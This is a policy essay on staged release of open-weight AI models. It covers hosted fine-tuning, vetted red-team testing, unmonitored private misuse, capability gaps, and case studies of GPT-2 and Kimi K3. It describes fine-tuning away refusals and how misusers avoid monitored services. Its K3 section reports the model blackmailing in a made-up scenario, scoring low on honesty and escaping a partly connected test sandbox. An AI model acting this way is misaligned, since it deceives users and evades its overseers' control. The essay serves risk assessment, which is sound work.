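Thinking Machines' *Tinker* guide describes a service in which the customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer, while the company's servers hold the model and do the heavy computing. The program sends training examples and specifies a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The server calculates the adjustment to the model and applies it when the program sends the command. The customer can then request answers from the changed model and continue training.

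Customers can also write their own loss function, provided it depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in the examples. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains how the server can train on such a formula without receiving it. The server sends back the logarithm of each token's probability, log *p*. The customer's computer then works out *c*, the rate at which the loss changes as that logarithm changes, and returns it. The server trains on a simpler formula:

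substitute loss = sum of *c* × log *p* over all the tokens

The server treats each *c* as a fixed number, so by the chain rule of calculus, the substitute adjusts the model exactly as the customer's own formula would. The procedure takes about 1.5 times as much computing as an ordinary training step.

This limits what the provider can learn from its records, because it receives the examples and the numbers but not the formula behind them. In reinforcement learning, the customer's program can grade the model's attempts on the customer's own machine. The provider can then see which attempts the training encouraged but may have to guess what the customer was trying to achieve.

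Tinker also limits how training changes the model. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is a table of weights, the modified model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*.

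Thinking Machines believes this method performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. Removing refusals takes so little training that a small addition to the model is probably enough. Its small size is more likely to limit someone who wants to teach the model a large body of new material.

### Changes that still need a copy

Researchers' use of open models gives a good idea of what hosted services leave out. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compares 258 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights with 137 papers that used closed models. It sorts the work into eight kinds of use, five of which always required the weights. Prompting didn't require them. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly required them because hosted versions were so limited.

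The papers on open models date from 2019 to 2024. Tinker gives users more control over fine-tuning than the hosted services Miller and colleagues describe, but users still can't do many of the things they could do with a downloaded copy of a model.

| Change | Tinker, while the weights are closed | Downloaded weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on chosen examples or rewards | Yes, through a small addition | Yes, including changes to every weight |
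| Continuing the original training on a large body of text | Only as far as the small addition allows | Yes |
| Editing the model's internal activity | No | Yes |
| Deleting weights or merging models | No | Yes |
| Compressing the model for cheaper machines | No | Yes |
| Running the result without the provider | No | Yes |

Hosted fine-tuning allows only some kinds of tampering. Customers can't edit the internal pattern behind a model's refusals, but they may still be able to train the model to comply, with much the same result. Hosted fine-tuning can therefore reveal a good deal about what a modified model could do, but much less about how cheaply people could run modified copies or how widely they would share them.

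For Inkling 2 Small, customers could not download their fine-tuned versions (checkpoints) until the company released the weights. This restriction keeps the closed stage reversible, but a customer could prepare a harmful version during that stage and download it on release day. A developer should therefore check the saved checkpoints before publishing the weights.

Hosted fine-tuning is much more practical than the other technical steps between hosting and full release that Casper and colleagues consider. A developer could split a model between the user's machine and its own server, but attackers might reconstruct the missing part, and constantly exchanging data would slow the model down. The developer could also make the model run only on secure hardware, which many users would not have. Or it could encrypt the weights and let only itself encrypt the inputs, but existing tools can handle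 only models with tens of millions of weights, and Inkling 2 Small has thousands of times as many.

### Whether to block harmful training data

Suppose a customer uploads examples that would teach a model to write convincing fraudulent emails. If the provider rejects the examples, it learns that someone wanted such a model, but not how well the model would have worked. It can find out by accepting them, but then it has helped the customer build a tool for fraud.

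Even a provider that cares only about preventing harm can't rely on blocking alone. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that people could use commercial fine-tuning services to weaken models' refusals. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, had warned in a January 2024 policy brief that closed models with hosted fine-tuning were much closer in risk to open ones. Thinking Machines accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than an ordinary API, but considers it safer than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor customers, keep some safeguards in place and withdraw access.

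Casper and colleagues reply that malicious users would have little reason to disguise their training data if developers leave it unrestricted at this stage, as the researchers expect. They therefore leave detecting disguised data off their list of open problems for staged release, although it is a hard problem for ordinary fine-tuning services.

This reply accepts some misuse in exchange for evidence. That is easiest to defend when the developer is almost certain to publish the weights, since people could soon misuse the model in private anyway. But in that case the evidence is unlikely to change the decision. When the developer is undecided, the evidence is more valuable, but allowing the misuse is harder to justify because the developer might never have released the weights.

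A provider could reduce this conflict by letting the harmful training run but withholding the harmful answers. The modified model would stay on the provider's servers, where staff could test it. This could work when the customer supplies all the desired answers in advance. It would not work well for reinforcement learning on a service like Tinker, because the customer's program has to receive the model's attempts to grade them. Customers who wanted a working harmful model would also soon notice that the service was useless to them.

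The provider also needs permission to study what its customers make. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows the company to review customers' data for safety purposes but bars it from using the data to develop or improve its technologies. It is unclear whether this lets the company test customers' modified models to help it decide whether to release a model's weights. A developer that wants this evidence should make its rights clear before hosted fine-tuning begins.

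### Why misusers might still hide

Casper and colleagues are right that when there is no filter, nobody needs to disguise data to get past one. But people who plan crimes have other reasons to hide what they are doing.

Customers may be breaking the law or their contract even if the provider accepts every file. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which also covers use through Tinker, bans help with fraud, malicious code and weapons capable of mass casualties. It also bans removing a model's safeguards to do anything else the policy prohibits. A contractual ban doesn't prevent the training, so the company could still observe it. But customers would have good reason not to label their data honestly if the labels showed that they were breaking the rules.

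The provider has its own legal worries. Tinker's terms make customers responsible for their fine-tuning and require them to cover the company's losses from claims that result from it. This indemnity protects the company only if the customer can pay, and it doesn't stop a victim from suing the company or a prosecutor from charging it. A provider that knowingly let someone train a model for a serious crime would be taking a large risk to gather evidence, and its lawyers would probably tell it to block the data.

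People who misuse the service would also leave records. Tinker customers must have accounts with accurate information, they usually have to pay, and the terms forbid them to hide their identity. The company may monitor their use and suspend them immediately if it finds a violation. Some criminals will use stolen or false identities, as they do on other services, but that takes work and carries risks they could avoid by training a downloaded model on their own machines.

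Many of the most worrying users may therefore stay away. A state with a private collection of software exploits would be very unlikely to upload it to an American company's servers. Other attackers can use an open model they already have, or wait. They lose very little by waiting if the developer says it will publish the weights next week.

Legitimate customers have much less reason to hide what they are doing. A company whose harmless training data accidentally weakens a model's refusals will probably not disguise that data, so hosted fine-tuning could be a good way to learn how often this happens. Security firms that train the model for defence can show how much better it gets at finding flaws, and some of that improvement would also help attackers.

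The earlier invented example can illustrate how much hosted fine-tuning might add. In that example, hosted use missed nine out of ten dangerous models, and the chance of danger could not fall below 27.8%. If hosted fine-tuning exposed the danger in a third of the missed models, six in ten dangerous models would remain hidden, and the lowest possible chance of danger would fall to about 20%. If most misusers stayed away and hosted fine-tuning exposed the danger in only a tenth of the missed models, the lowest possible chance would still be about 26%.

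### Open access or a vetted group

A developer can get around much of this by asking trusted people to attempt the misuse. These testers would be allowed to train the model for harmful tasks in a secure environment and would report what they tried. They would have no reason to hide failed attempts, which are the hardest results to learn about from the public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous modification takes an average of 1,000 hours of deliberate work to find, and that each hour has the same chance of success. Then

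chance of finding it = 1 − *e*^(−hours / 1,000)

If five customers among thousands each spend ten hours on harmful training, they have about a 5% chance of finding the modification, compared with about 86% for twenty vetted researchers who each spend 100 hours. Suppose the chance of danger starts at 30% and a safe model produces no such finding. That chance then falls to about 29% if the customers find nothing, or to about 5% if the researchers find nothing. The developer would also know how many hours the researchers had worked, but could only guess how much effort the public had put into misuse.

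The researchers' advantage is smaller if they all think alike. Twenty people with similar training may miss a way to commit fraud that one experienced criminal would quickly find, and they may lack the private data that a state could use. A vetted group is therefore better for testing a danger that someone has already thought of, while open access is better for finding unexpected uses and accidental damage.

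Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for projects on the safety of open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested project is to test whether fine-tuning can improve a model's defensive skills while barely improving its offensive ones. The answer would be useful before a release, and ordinary customers have little reason to look for it.

Tinker credits don't give researchers access to a model's internals, which the July plan treats separately. With that access, a vetted group could try changes that hosted fine-tuning doesn't allow, such as editing internal activity or deleting weights. Thinking Machines compares this to crash-testing cars. Researchers can do this work on the developer's own machines without taking a copy of the model.

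Such a group would probably have to be small, since each extra person with deep access could cause a leak. The developer would therefore have to choose its members carefully. A group made up only of people who study AI models could miss dangers that a biologist, a fraud investigator or a professional hacker would recognise. The developer could also tell the group about unexpected misuse by ordinary Tinker customers, and ask it to find out how much worse that misuse could become with full control of the model.

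## Use that nobody monitors, and what earlier open models reveal about it

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can remove the refusals or fine-tune the model for harm and measure the result, but it cannot test what strangers will do with the weights in private. The developer might find that an altered model succeeds in 5% of attempts at some kind of fraud, but not whether 20 people or 20,000 will try. It also cannot test the tools that people will build around the model over the following years.

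### Who avoids a monitored service

Hosted use is a poor guide to private use because people don't do the same things in both. The clearest evidence comes from child abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such imagery and works to get it removed, follows dark-web forums where offenders trade advice. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), offenders there warn each other against cloud-based models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company could keep their data and trace them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. These offenders still prefer open models, which run offline without any moderation.

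A provider can't estimate the total number of offenders by multiplying the number it catches, because it can't tell from its own records what share it has caught. If it catches 20, there may be 25 in all or 2,000.

Some people with something to hide do use hosted models, though. Forums ban people for using them, which suggests that it happens, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have caught state-backed hackers using theirs. In its comment to NTIA, Hugging Face said that APIs can make models available even to malicious users, and that a hosted service may be so large that its risks, even with controls, exceed those of an open model. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because people can use hosted models without expensive hardware, and the best ones are more capable than any model they can download.

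Misusers' choice between a hosted model and open weights probably depends heavily on what they would lose if a provider caught them. A government hacker may lose an account and open another, while someone who makes child abuse imagery can go to prison. A provider's records are therefore likely to be a better guide to state espionage than to the making of child abuse imagery.

Hugging Face also suggested three conditions for open weights to be riskier than an API: the misuse must require fine-tuning that the API doesn't offer, software must be able to recognise the harmful content easily, and the host's safeguards must withstand simple evasion. Abuse imagery from custom models meets these conditions fairly well, at least where the host has good safeguards. Hacking meets them less well, because code that attacks a system can look much like code that tests one. A host that can't tell them apart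 loses some of its advantage over open weights.

Criminals' choice between hosted and open models also depends on how far ahead the hosted models are. As open models catch up, criminals lose less capability by leaving a monitored service. A provider could then see misuse fall because the misusers had left, and mistake this for a sign that releasing weights had become safer.

### Stable Diffusion's hosted test

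Stability AI let people try its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the chat platform Discord before it published the weights. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and that the company had gained "numerous insights" from them. According to the AI news site ActuIA, Stability AI announced access for about 1,000 researchers on August 10, 2022, and released the model to the public on August 22. At 1.7 million images a day, the testers would have made about 20 million in those 12 days.

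This was a large test of the hosted model, and Stability AI could have learned from it what people wanted to make, which prompts produced distorted pictures, and what kinds of forbidden images people would openly request.

The test was a poor way to learn about the misuse that followed. Offenders trained open image generators on abuse imagery, and Casper and colleagues report that such modified models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. The Discord testers could only send prompts and could not train the model. Anyone who planned to make such images also had good reason not to try it on a company's server.

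Much of this misuse relies on low-rank adaptation, the fine-tuning method Tinker uses, which also runs on an ordinary home computer. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined one dark-web forum that offered 202 custom models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims. The files are small and work offline, so people can keep passing them on after a website deletes them. Hosting the model on Discord for more months would not have revealed any of this, because other people built these tools after they had the weights.

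People could foresee some of the danger without a test. Four days before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) pointed out that the model lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures, and described an ethical controversy over the plan to release it. Thinking about what people might do in private with an unfiltered image generator gave a better warning than the testers' 20 million images could.

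Examining the training data would also have been a good way to look for risks. IWF explains that a model that has learned the concepts of a child and of sexual activity can combine them unless something prevents it. A developer can reduce this risk by removing material before training. Casper and colleagues found that the technical report for the first Stable Diffusion models mentioned no safety-related selection of training data, though the developers may have done some without reporting it.

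It is hard to use adversarial fine-tuning to test whether a model can generate child abuse imagery, though it would be the obvious test for most other dangers. British law makes it illegal to generate such imagery by any means, so a developer can't fine-tune its model to produce it and count the results. The British government has moved to let designated bodies, such as the IWF, test models for this ability. Elsewhere, a developer may have to rely on indirect tests and on what it knows about the training data.

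### What the abuse figures can establish

In October 2026, IWF announced that it had found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). If the second half of the year matches the first, the annual total will be about 2.8 times that of 2025. The number of videos had already increased much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

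These counts could rise because IWF's analysts searched more or in better places. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says its video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, which makes a real increase likely.

Children had also reported more faked or manipulated images of themselves to a British removal service by early October than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Some of those images may have come from hosted apps that digitally undress people in photographs, so the increase isn't necessarily due to open models.

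These figures can't be used to calculate how much harm the release of Stable Diffusion caused, because they combine images from many models, and offenders might have found another tool if Stability AI had kept its weights private. But the figures probably understate the total amount of AI abuse imagery. IWF says that a substantial share is on offline devices and encrypted networks, where it can't see it. Its experts can recognise some images as artificial only because they know the child and that the event never happened.

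### Following a model after its release

Developers and researchers can still learn something about how people use a model once its weights are public, but much less directly than by reading a provider's logs.

Download counts are the easiest figures to find, but they don't show how many people use a model or what they do with it. One company's software may download the same file a thousand times, and one person can download it once and share it with a whole forum.

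Public catalogues of modified models reveal more about what people build. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) says developers had shared more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. That is far too many to check by hand, and the person who uploads a model also writes its description. Casper and colleagues say platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify even the models that break the platforms' rules. The catalogues also omit versions that people keep to themselves.

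If a modified model has no reliable description, researchers can compare its weights with those of known models to identify which one it came from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model is much closer to its original than to a model trained separately, and statistical tests can detect the difference.

Comparing one pair of models takes little computation, but Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing the origins of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and people may upload thousands of new models in a day. Existing methods mostly assume that a model has a single parent, so they do badly on models made by merging several others. They also struggle with models that were trained on another model's answers rather than built from its weights. Tracing is harder still when people deliberately disguise a model's origins.

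A developer can make its model easier to recognise by putting a watermark in the weights, such as an unusual response to a particular input or a faint pattern in the numbers, but compressing, fine-tuning or merging the model can make the watermark undetectable. Images sometimes carry a record of the model and additional files that produced them. IWF's analysts can read this record, but offenders can often delete it.

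All these methods require a copy of the model or something it produced. Incident reports instead begin when a victim, a researcher or the police notice a harm and try to find out what caused it. They are the most relevant evidence for deciding about a release, but they leave out crimes that nobody discovers and crimes in which nobody notices that AI was used. AI use is harder to notice in a fraudulent email, which usually looks like any other, than in a picture, which may be recognisably artificial.

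### Judging a model by those already open

A developer that can't foresee how people will use its model can look at how they have used a similar one. It can also estimate the marginal risk of its own release, which is the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older technology, such as search engines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024), proposes a way to do this.

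In the framework proposed by Kapoor and colleagues, an analyst names a specific threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and what defences exist. The analyst next looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, known as marginal risk, considers how easily defenders could handle it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse. OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on comparisons with models that were already open, as did Thinking Machines with Inkling.

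Delaying a release can improve such a comparison. Suppose a developer starts hosting a model in January, a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable one in April, and the first developer decides in October whether to release its own. By then it can look at what people built with the rival's model over six months and what harm came to light. The rival's release also reduces the marginal risk of a second one, because people who wanted an open model that good already have one.

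The developer's own hosted users contribute nothing to either benefit. It could have kept its model entirely private from January to October and learned just as much from the rival's release. The amount of evidence it gets depends on a simple subtraction:

months of evidence = length of the closed period − months until a comparable open model appears

If the answer is zero or less, the developer has no such evidence, so the likely waiting time matters. Researchers estimate it by measuring how far open models trail closed ones.

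### How far open models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates the gap in hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. It also tested how far they could get by themselves in simulated computer networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

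AISI concluded that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made a similar estimate for general ability by finding the first public closed model to match each open model's score.

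| What was measured | Open model | Closed model for comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
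| General ability, on December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Level with Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| General ability, on December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Level with Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

If these gaps persist, a developer with one of the best closed models would have to wait several months for other people's releases to provide any evidence about an open model of that strength. A closed period of a week or two would usually be far too short. A developer whose model is well behind the best open ones can make the comparison immediately, without hosting its model. The developer of the most capable open model at any given time has no open equivalent to learn from.

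The gap also grows each day until a better open model appears, and then it drops. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind 29 days later. AISI also warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Similar scores don't make two models equally dangerous. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the long attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 465* that this fits a wider pattern, in which open models can look very strong while lacking some of the general ability of closed ones. Kimi K3 is another example. Raschka puts it only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights were released, but a preliminary assessment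 by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models at hacking.

Price also matters, because a cheap model lets an attacker make many more attempts. AISI calculated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A developer that wants to use another model as a guide should modify both models and then compare them on the particular abilities it is worried about.

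### How small additions accumulate

OpenAI's researchers worried that a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous open model. Suppose each developer accepts a release that makes some dangerous ability 5% greater than in the best existing open model. After 12 such releases, the ability will have grown by about 80% (1.05^12 ≈ 1.8), even though no developer approved an increase of more than 5%.

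Developers can track the total risk from open models by also comparing each new model with what people could download on a fixed date, but this doesn't settle who should stop releasing them. A developer that withholds its model after a rival has published an equally good one will prevent little harm, so it may be right that its own release would add little. To limit the total risk, developers would have to agree on a maximum level of danger for open models, or a government would have to set one.

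Comparison also carries forward earlier mistakes. If one company releases a model without testing what people could turn it into, and a second company uses that model as its standard, the second company is relying on a release decision made without that testing, however careful its own measurements are.

### Late and missing reports

Harm can take years to show up in the records. A company deciding in November 2022 whether to publish the weights of its own image generator might have been reassured by the short record of Stable Diffusion, which had been public for three months. IWF didn't begin monitoring AI imagery until early 2023 and published its first report on it that October. The large increase in videos came in 2025.

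Even a long record can omit a serious problem. If investigators have a 1% chance of discovering each incident involving a model and tracing it to that model, the chance that they miss all of 50 incidents is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The 1% is hypothetical, and nobody knows the true figure for most kinds of private misuse. A record with no incidents is reassuring only if investigators would probably have found any harm.

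Late and missing reports make an open model's record a poor guide to how much harm it has done. They matter less for the claim that a new model adds little harm because people already have one as good. In November 2022, for example, the second image generator might have added little harm even though the total harm from such models was about to grow. The claim fails when the new model can do something the old ones can't. The record of still-image generators would have been little help in deciding whether to release a video generator.

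### Who should have to prove what

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if they have reasonably confident evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk they can't reduce by less burdensome means. Otherwise, the commentary warns, people and businesses will depend on a few companies for technology they can't inspect or adapt. It adds that others can also reduce the harm from misuse, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons.

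Hedlin (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, based on competition between countries. An American ban would leave the market to Chinese models, which people everywhere could still download, so Hedlin wants the US government to fund the development of safer open models.

These are good arguments against a general ban. A ban also applies to models that would have done no harm, and its benefits are doubtful if equally capable models remain available from abroad. But the AI Frontiers commentary dates from August 2025, when it could say that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Anthropic has since found individuals using its models for hacking campaigns that would once have required many skilled people. Harm from abuse imagery has also already occurred.

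A developer deciding whether to publish weights is also in a different position from a government considering a ban. The developer can delay the release, though some people would have to go without the model in the meantime, but it can't take the weights back once they are published. Much of the evidence of harm from private use can arrive only after the release, so the developer can't sensibly require confident evidence of that harm before it agrees to wait. It also can't sensibly require proof that a release will be harmless, because that proof is just as unavailable.

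AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require leading developers to get outside evaluations before a release, share the findings with public institutes and document their reasons. If a developer bases its decision on a comparison with earlier open models, the document should state which models it used, how long people have had them, and who was looking for harm during that time.

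## What closed periods have shown in practice

A release can test the argument only if people outside the company studied the model both while it was just hosted and after its weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro come closest to meeting this condition. GPT-2 is a useful contrast because OpenAI published weights at every stage.

### GPT-2

OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in February 2019. It withheld three larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. It then published versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. In May it also released samples of text from all four versions, so that outsiders could start building tools to detect text from models they didn't yet have.

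Solaiman and colleagues describe agreements with four research groups, which received a copy of GPT-2, access to the larger versions through a secure interface, or both. One group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied a risk that requires access to the weights. It assembled four collections of extremist writing and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. The researchers had no good way to score ideology directly, so they looked at the most distinctive words in each copy's output and at how cleanly the texts separated by topic. They concluded that GPT-2 learned the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly and could produce consistent text in that style.

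Fine-tuning also made the text harder to recognise as machine-written. A detector called GROVER caught only a small share of the text the extremist copies generated. But it hardly ever mistook human writing for a machine's, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would be suspicious. The detector could therefore still help expose an account that posted a lot.

OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In an earlier experiment with a different method, accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews. The gap between 95% and 76% is partly due to the change of detector, but a developer that had tested only the original model would still have overestimated how well detection works after fine-tuning.

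The staged release was also meant to show how the danger grew with model size. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article and picked out the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time and those of the two larger versions around 75% of the time, about the same as real *Times* articles. When Kreps and McCain repeated the study without selecting the best stories, the gap between the two largest versions was again smaller than the gap between the 355-million and 774-million versions.

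The August model was a good guide to how convincing the November model would be, but the May model would have led people to underestimate the August one. Detection was also difficult to predict from smaller versions, because detectors trained on text from those versions did worse on text from the larger ones.

OpenAI monitored public forums for misuse throughout. It found no direct misuse and only a few explicit plans. The people who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little technical understanding, and such discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI had no logs to search, and it acknowledged that reading forums could miss skilled criminals and states. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

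Nine quiet months with GPT-2 are thus different evidence from nine quiet months on a hosted service. Anyone could have fine-tuned the smaller versions of GPT-2 for harm, so the danger had a chance to arise, but OpenAI could see little of what people did. On a hosted service, the developer can see much more of what people do, but this danger has little chance to arise. OpenAI's most direct evidence about fine-tuning for harm came from researchers who deliberately tried it, and it learned much less from watching the public.

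OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 and later published them, giving the lack of observed misuse as one reason. It also cited the model's benefits and what it had learned from its partners. Another reason was that withholding the model no longer offered much protection, since others could reproduce it. A group that included students at Brown University had already published a similar model, partly to show that this was possible. OpenAI might therefore have released the full model even if its monitoring had produced no useful information.

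OpenAI chose its own partners, which may have limited what they looked for. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that a staged release may not reveal every possible use, and recommended letting a neutral third party decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

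Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27, the deadline it had set. The closed period lasted 11 days.

On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning them into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). They also ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

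The institutes also tested K3 on the simulated company network that AISI had used for earlier open models. K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real attacks may be harder, because the simulated network has no active defenders and doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

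Someone could use this assessment to argue for or against publishing the weights. K3 was far behind the best closed models, but it was better at hacking than the leading model that people could already download. In earlier tests, four publicly available models, all closed, had completed the network attack. For attackers who avoid monitored services, the comparison with other open models matters more.

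The gap between K3 and the American models was also less reassuring than it looked. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but the public can only use them with the safeguards on. For an ordinary attacker, K3 may therefore have been closer to the best available tool than it was in the tests.

Moonshot published the weights four days after the assessment. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, they came with a 47-page technical report and an unusually restrictive licence. The restrictions the article describes are commercial obligations for companies that sell access to the model, and they would do little to stop a criminal.

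This useful evidence came out during the closed period, but the institutes got it by testing K3 themselves, not by watching what the public did with it. Moonshot could have learned the same things earlier by giving the institutes private access before the launch.

The way Moonshot hosted K3 also limited the institutes to a selected set of tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro only once the weights were public. A developer that wants thorough outside testing to inform its decision on whether to release the weights would have to give testers better access beforehand.

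### What people found once they had K3's weights

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the company tested its own copy of the model on short technical tasks, longer attacks with many stages, and an open-ended search for flaws in real software. K3 was the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen complete one of the longer attacks. At the end of 2025, every model publicly evaluated on those attacks, open or closed, had scored zero. In the open-ended search, K3 made progress but had no verified success.

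In these results, as in the July assessment, K3 was clearly better at long attacks than GLM-5.2 but still behind the leading closed models. The hosted tests therefore gave a roughly correct idea of how well the unmodified model could hack. One likely reason is that K3's weak safeguards did not stop evaluators from using it for attacks, so they concealed little of its ability. The results don't show how much K3 could improve with further training, because Irregular describes running the model without any.

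Hosted tests were a much worse guide to K3's knowledge of dangerous biology. In August, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the official weights run by another company, Together. Moonshot's filter returned blank answers to 93.1% of the questions in a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Agarwal also reports that K3 answered 88.9% of such questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o's 85.0%. K3 could not have reached that score on Moonshot's service, because the filter blanked most of the answers.

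Someone who tested K3 only through Moonshot's service in August would have learned a lot about the filter but very little about the information the model contained. So hosted access can reveal one of a model's dangers fairly well while revealing almost nothing about another.

Agarwal found large differences in behaviour as well.

| Test | Moonshot's service | Official weights run by Together |
| --- | --- | --- |
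| Blackmail in a made-up scenario | 4% of runs | 22% to 26%, depending on the grading method |
| Honesty when the model has a reason to lie (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users of something plainly harmful | 0% | 58% |

These differences are not a clean measure of what hosting conceals, because the conditions differed in more than one way. K3 reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service, where a filter was active, but ran on Together's with reasoning off and no such filter. A model may well lie more often when it answers without reasoning first, whoever runs it.

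Reasoning and filtering can each be on or off, but Agarwal tested only two of the four combinations. The most useful missing combination is K3 with reasoning on and no filter, which anyone who can run the weights can test. If its honesty score stayed near 0.94, the lack of reasoning would probably explain most of the drop. Agarwal warns against judging K3 by any single setup. The samples were also fairly small. With 100 runs, the true blackmail rate on Moonshot's service could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

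Some findings after K3's release had little to do with its weights being public. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported in August that K3 had escaped from a test environment, which it wrongly attributed to the British government. The environment belonged to a security firm that had built it with AISI's software and left it partly connected to the internet, as eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* explains. A hosted model can escape in the same way, so a longer closed period might have revealed this behaviour before the release.

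### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking data

Moonshot began hosting K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights 12 days later, on November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the model is a version of K3 with much more post-training.

This extra training steadily improved the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, though Moonshot had not intended to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

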